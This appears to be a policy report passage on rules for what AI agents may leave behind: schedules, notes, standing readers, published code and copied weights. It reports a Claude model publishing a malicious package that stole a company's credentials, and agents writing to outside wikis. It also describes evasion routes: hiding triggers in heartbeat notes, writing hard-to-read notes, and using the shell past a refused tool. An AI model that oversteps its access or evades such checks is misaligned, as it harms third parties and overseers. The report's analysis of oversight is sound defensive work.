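Program code can also be harmful without starting anything by itself. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's systems. The evaluators had told the model that it had no internet access, but it had access by mistake. The model published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting the company to install it.

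The package was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the company's login details to Claude, which used them to reach more of the company's systems. Claude had not known the company existed. PyPI's security systems removed the package. Anthropic reports that Claude did not copy itself out or deliberately try to escape the test environment in any of its three incidents.

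On PyPI, the package was stored data. Its code ran only when another system installed it, so an inspector examining the package and the evaluators' own machines would have found nothing that initiates action. A supporter of the line could object that the security company's scanner was already running and reading packages, so the scanner and the package together formed a trigger. This is correct, but a rule that counted every such reader on the internet would make it unlawful to publish any Python package, because scanners install harmless packages too.

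A narrower rule could forbid an agent from putting code where other people's machines are likely to run it, unless a principal has approved. It would apply at upload, before anyone installs the code. The rule would still need a technical barrier behind it, because a model that meant to follow it could mistake the real internet for a simulation. According to Anthropic, Claude noted early in the run that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.

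### The weekly report

Suppose the administrator's manager asks an agent to produce a report on disk use every Monday at 09:00. Under both the broad and narrow readings of "request", the clock starts each report, so a ban on the power to initiate action would forbid the job.

Many useful jobs run on a schedule. GitLab suggests sorting new problem reports every day, investigating test failures every hour and scanning for security weaknesses every week. Without schedules, somebody would have to request the hourly check 8,760 times a year. GitLab, which sells this feature, points out that "when the person responsible is out, the work waits." A ban may therefore increase risk if it delays security scans.

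A supporter of the ban might reply that asking for a weekly report takes a few seconds and prompts the manager to consider whether anyone still needs it. That works for the report, but nobody would request a check every hour, day and night.

This problem can be fixed without abandoning the line if a request stays new until a person or program has carried it out. The manager can then ask in January for thirteen reports, one for each Monday until the end of March, and each report will be work that somebody requested. In practice, this list is a weekly job with an end date, so a rule that allows it has little reason to forbid a weekly job whose owner has approved both the action and the end date.

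### A note in place of a trigger

A company might ban unapproved schedules but approve an OpenClaw heartbeat that checks the administrator's inbox every 30 minutes. An agent barred from writing cron entries could then add "After 02:00, check the disk" to the heartbeat's checklist. The disk check would usually happen by 02:30, and the job table would not change.

In principle, the ban covers a note that leads the heartbeat to start a disk check, because the test is what the present programs and settings would eventually do. But an inspector who compares the company's triggers with its list of approved ones will find no difference, because only the text that the heartbeat reads has changed.

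A dormant trigger is harder to detect when its condition is written in prose. *The Agent Board* (Hunt, Nguyen and Gill, 2026) describes a system in which agents leave tasks on a shared table. An agent that has to wait writes down what it is waiting for, sets a "watch" on the task and ends its turn. While it waits, it has no running process, open connection or scheduled check. When another job finishes, a second agent called the Board Keeper reads the waiting tasks, decides which ones the result is relevant to and posts the result on those tasks. The post sets off the watch, which wakes the first agent.

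An inspector could list the watches, but a watch shows only that an agent is waiting for some change to a task. To learn what will wake the agent and what it will do next, the inspector has to understand the note. A keyword search would not be enough. In a simulation by Hunt and colleagues, a word-matching program missed 132 of 250 waiting tasks because the notes and the announcements described the same job differently. A small language model in the Board Keeper's role missed 9 and never woke the wrong task. An inspector could use a model in the same way, but these notes were short, clear and honest, and an agent trying to evade a ban would write notes that are harder to interpret.

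Developers have an innocent reason to build such systems, because they can save money. In another of the simulations, waiting for a job through the board used about 920 tokens whether the job took ten minutes or a day. An agent that checked every 15 minutes and kept its whole history used about 152,000 tokens over a day. A plain script that watched the job and called the agent once used only about 205, a result Hunt and colleagues report even though they work for Corvic, which makes the board. The simulations used one small model and an easy task, so the exact figures will not carry over to real products.

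Regulating the standing reader is the most practical answer to the trick. A heartbeat is itself a trigger, so whoever approves it could also limit which files it reads, who may write to them and what it may do in response. This matters more as products with standing readers spread. Hunt and colleagues mention three from 2026 (Meta's Muse, OpenAI's dots and SpaceXAI's Grok Bot) that give agents their own computers and let them persist after a conversation ends.

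### Three rules and eight artefacts

Given these objections, this section compares the line with a stricter rule and a more detailed one. The three rules and the verdicts below are this report's own and do not come from any law or study.

*Rule A* forbids an agent to leave anything behind. *Rule B*, the proposed line, forbids any artefact that can start an action without a new human request. *Rule C* forbids such an artefact unless a principal has approved its trigger, action and end date. Rule C also forbids an agent to copy weights anywhere without a principal's permission, and lets it put data or code before a standing reader only if a principal has allowed this and the entry records where it came from.

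The comparison assumes the narrow reading of "request", under which a stranger cannot make one. It also assumes that an inspector applying Rule B examines the artefact and the principal's own systems, but not every computer on the internet.

| Artefact | Assumed right answer | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plain notes file that no program reads | Permit | Forbids, wrongly | Permits | Permits |
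| A memory entry of recorded origin that loads when the user, who has turned memory on, opens a session | Permit | Forbids, wrongly | Permits | Permits |
| A weekly report that a principal has approved until a set date | Permit | Forbids, wrongly | Forbids, wrongly | Permits |
| An hourly retry of a failed upload, without an end date, that the agent set up without telling anyone | Forbid | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
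| An open webhook through which any stranger can start an agent that holds stored credentials | Forbid | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| An idle server that answers only its principal | Permit | Forbids, wrongly | Permits | Permits |
| Weights copied to outside storage without permission | Forbid | Forbids | Permits, wrongly | Forbids |
| A harmful package published without permission | Forbid | Forbids | Permits, wrongly | Forbids |
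| **Wrongful bans** | | **4** | **1** | **0** |
| **Wrongful permissions** | | **0** | **2** | **0** |

Rule C's exceptions and additions were written to correct Rule B's errors on these same cases, so its perfect score is not evidence that it would work. Small changes to the cases would produce errors. If the manager wanted the weekly report indefinitely, Rule C would forbid it because it has no end date. If the retry job were set to give up after three attempts, many people would call it harmless, but all three rules would still forbid it. If the memory entry contained a false claim with an accurate record of its origin, both Rule B and Rule C would allow it.

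The result for Rule B also depends on the assumptions. If "request" is read broadly, a stranger who calls the open webhook has made a request, so Rule B would wrongly permit three cases. If the idle server were a public website, Rule B would wrongly ban it under the narrow reading, bringing its wrongful bans to two.

Counting errors treats a lost weekly report and a stolen model as equally bad. Suppose a wrongful permission is w times as bad as a wrongful ban. Rule A then has a weighted error total of 4 and Rule B has 1 + 2w, so Rule A has the lower total when w is more than 1.5. Most people would probably put w far above 1.5 for stolen weights.

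That calculation assumes every kind of artefact is equally common, which is clearly false. If agents left 10,000 useful notes for each unauthorised copy of a model, Rule A would forbid all 10,000 notes to stop the one copy. Rule A would also be the hardest rule to obey, since a coding agent that isn't allowed to leave anything behind can't deliver code. Rule B is more sensible for everyday work, but without a separate rule on weights it permits unauthorised copies of a model, the artefact that could matter most.

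### Duties that vary with the artefact

A rule could set a different duty for each grade instead of drawing one line between what an AI may and may not lawfully leave behind. It could require disclosure for stored data, approval and expiry for triggers, and a reliable way to stop running processes. ControlAI's draft bill offers some precedent for scaling duties this way, since it would require the precautions it imposes on AI developers to be proportionate to the risk that their work will improve dangerous skills.

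Disclosure for data would mean giving the user, at the end of a session, a list of the files the agent had created or changed. The harness should compile the list by comparing the disk before and after, because an agent's own account may be wrong. Hunt and colleagues looked at 16 real delegations on their board, and all three that failed had been recorded as "done". The comparison takes almost no effort to run, but reading the results takes more of the user's attention, and few people will read a list of 300 files. A short list of only the files outside the project and those that some program loads automatically would be more useful.

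Disclosure takes more work when agents write to other people's systems. OpenAI had to notify more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity, which included leaving messages on public wikis, according to Tom's Guide. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six, across three incidents, in which a model had broken into real systems. It identified all three incidents within a day of starting the review, but the earliest dated from April, about three months before. The two affected organisations it had reached had not noticed anything. In such cases, only the agent's developer is well placed to disclose the activity, because it holds the transcripts.

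A principal would approve each trigger along with its action, credentials and end date, and the scheduler would delete the trigger on that date unless somebody renewed it. The agents in *ReLiveGym* can already attach a note explaining each trigger's purpose, which would help whoever decides whether to renew it. On GitLab, each automation runs under its own account with limited permissions, so an auditor can distinguish its actions from those of staff.

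The main drawback is the staff time required. For example, a company with 1,000 scheduled jobs, each needing a two-minute renewal every three months, would spend about 133 hours a year on renewals. The renewals would catch abandoned jobs only if people read what they were renewing. Expiry is a particular problem for quarterly jobs, because if one expired shortly before its next run, people might not notice until the accounts were late.

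The approval step also has to cover every way an agent can schedule a job. In the systems that Li and colleagues tested, each tool had its own access checks, so an agent could use the shell to make a file change that the file tool had refused. Similarly, a confirmation box in a harness's scheduling tool would not stop an agent from writing a cron entry directly. Li and colleagues judge protections by three long-standing criteria: a program must not be able to bypass the check, it must not be able to tamper with it, and people must be able to verify it. They find that rules written in a model's prompt meet none of these. The administrator could meet the first criterion by denying the agent's account the right to change job tables and installing approved entries from a separate account.

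**A reliable stop for processes.** When a user tells the harness to stop a task, the harness should end the program and everything it started, and check with the operating system that they have ended before reporting success. The maker of the harness could test this before each release by running a program that starts a second program, which starts a third. The tester would then ask the harness to stop the task and check the operating system's process list for any of the three programs that are still running. The version of Claude Code that Li and colleagues examined would have failed this test. Of the three duties, this is probably the easiest to check, because the test takes minutes and needs no judgement about what a process might do. However, it covers only processes that the harness can reach, not a copy of an agent on a stranger's server.

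Copied weights and published code also need separate treatment under this scheme, because a duty to disclose them to a user would be far too weak. Developers are the natural choice to check for copied weights, since they control the servers the weights leave from. They would pay for the monitoring, which would also delay staff who have a good reason to move a large file. A law could also require developers to report every unauthorised copy, whereas California's law requires a report only after an injury. Registries are well placed to check published code because every upload passes through them, but PyPI removed Claude's package only after 15 systems had run it.

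Graded duties are more lenient than Rule C towards honest mistakes. An agent that failed to mention a notes file would breach a duty to disclose, and would remedy the breach by disclosing the file. The two schemes hardly differ on triggers, as both depend on approval and an end date. Neither would restrain a criminal who runs agents and ignores the rules, but if every legitimate trigger had an owner, an unapproved one on a victim's machine would be easier to recognise.

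When an artefact's grade changed, the duties attached to it would have to change too. For example, when a new heartbeat makes an old note part of a trigger, the agent that wrote the note is no longer running, so the person installing the heartbeat would have to review the folder. On a small server this means reading a few files, but a company that connects a standing reader to ten years of shared documents could not read them all and would have to restrict what the reader can do.
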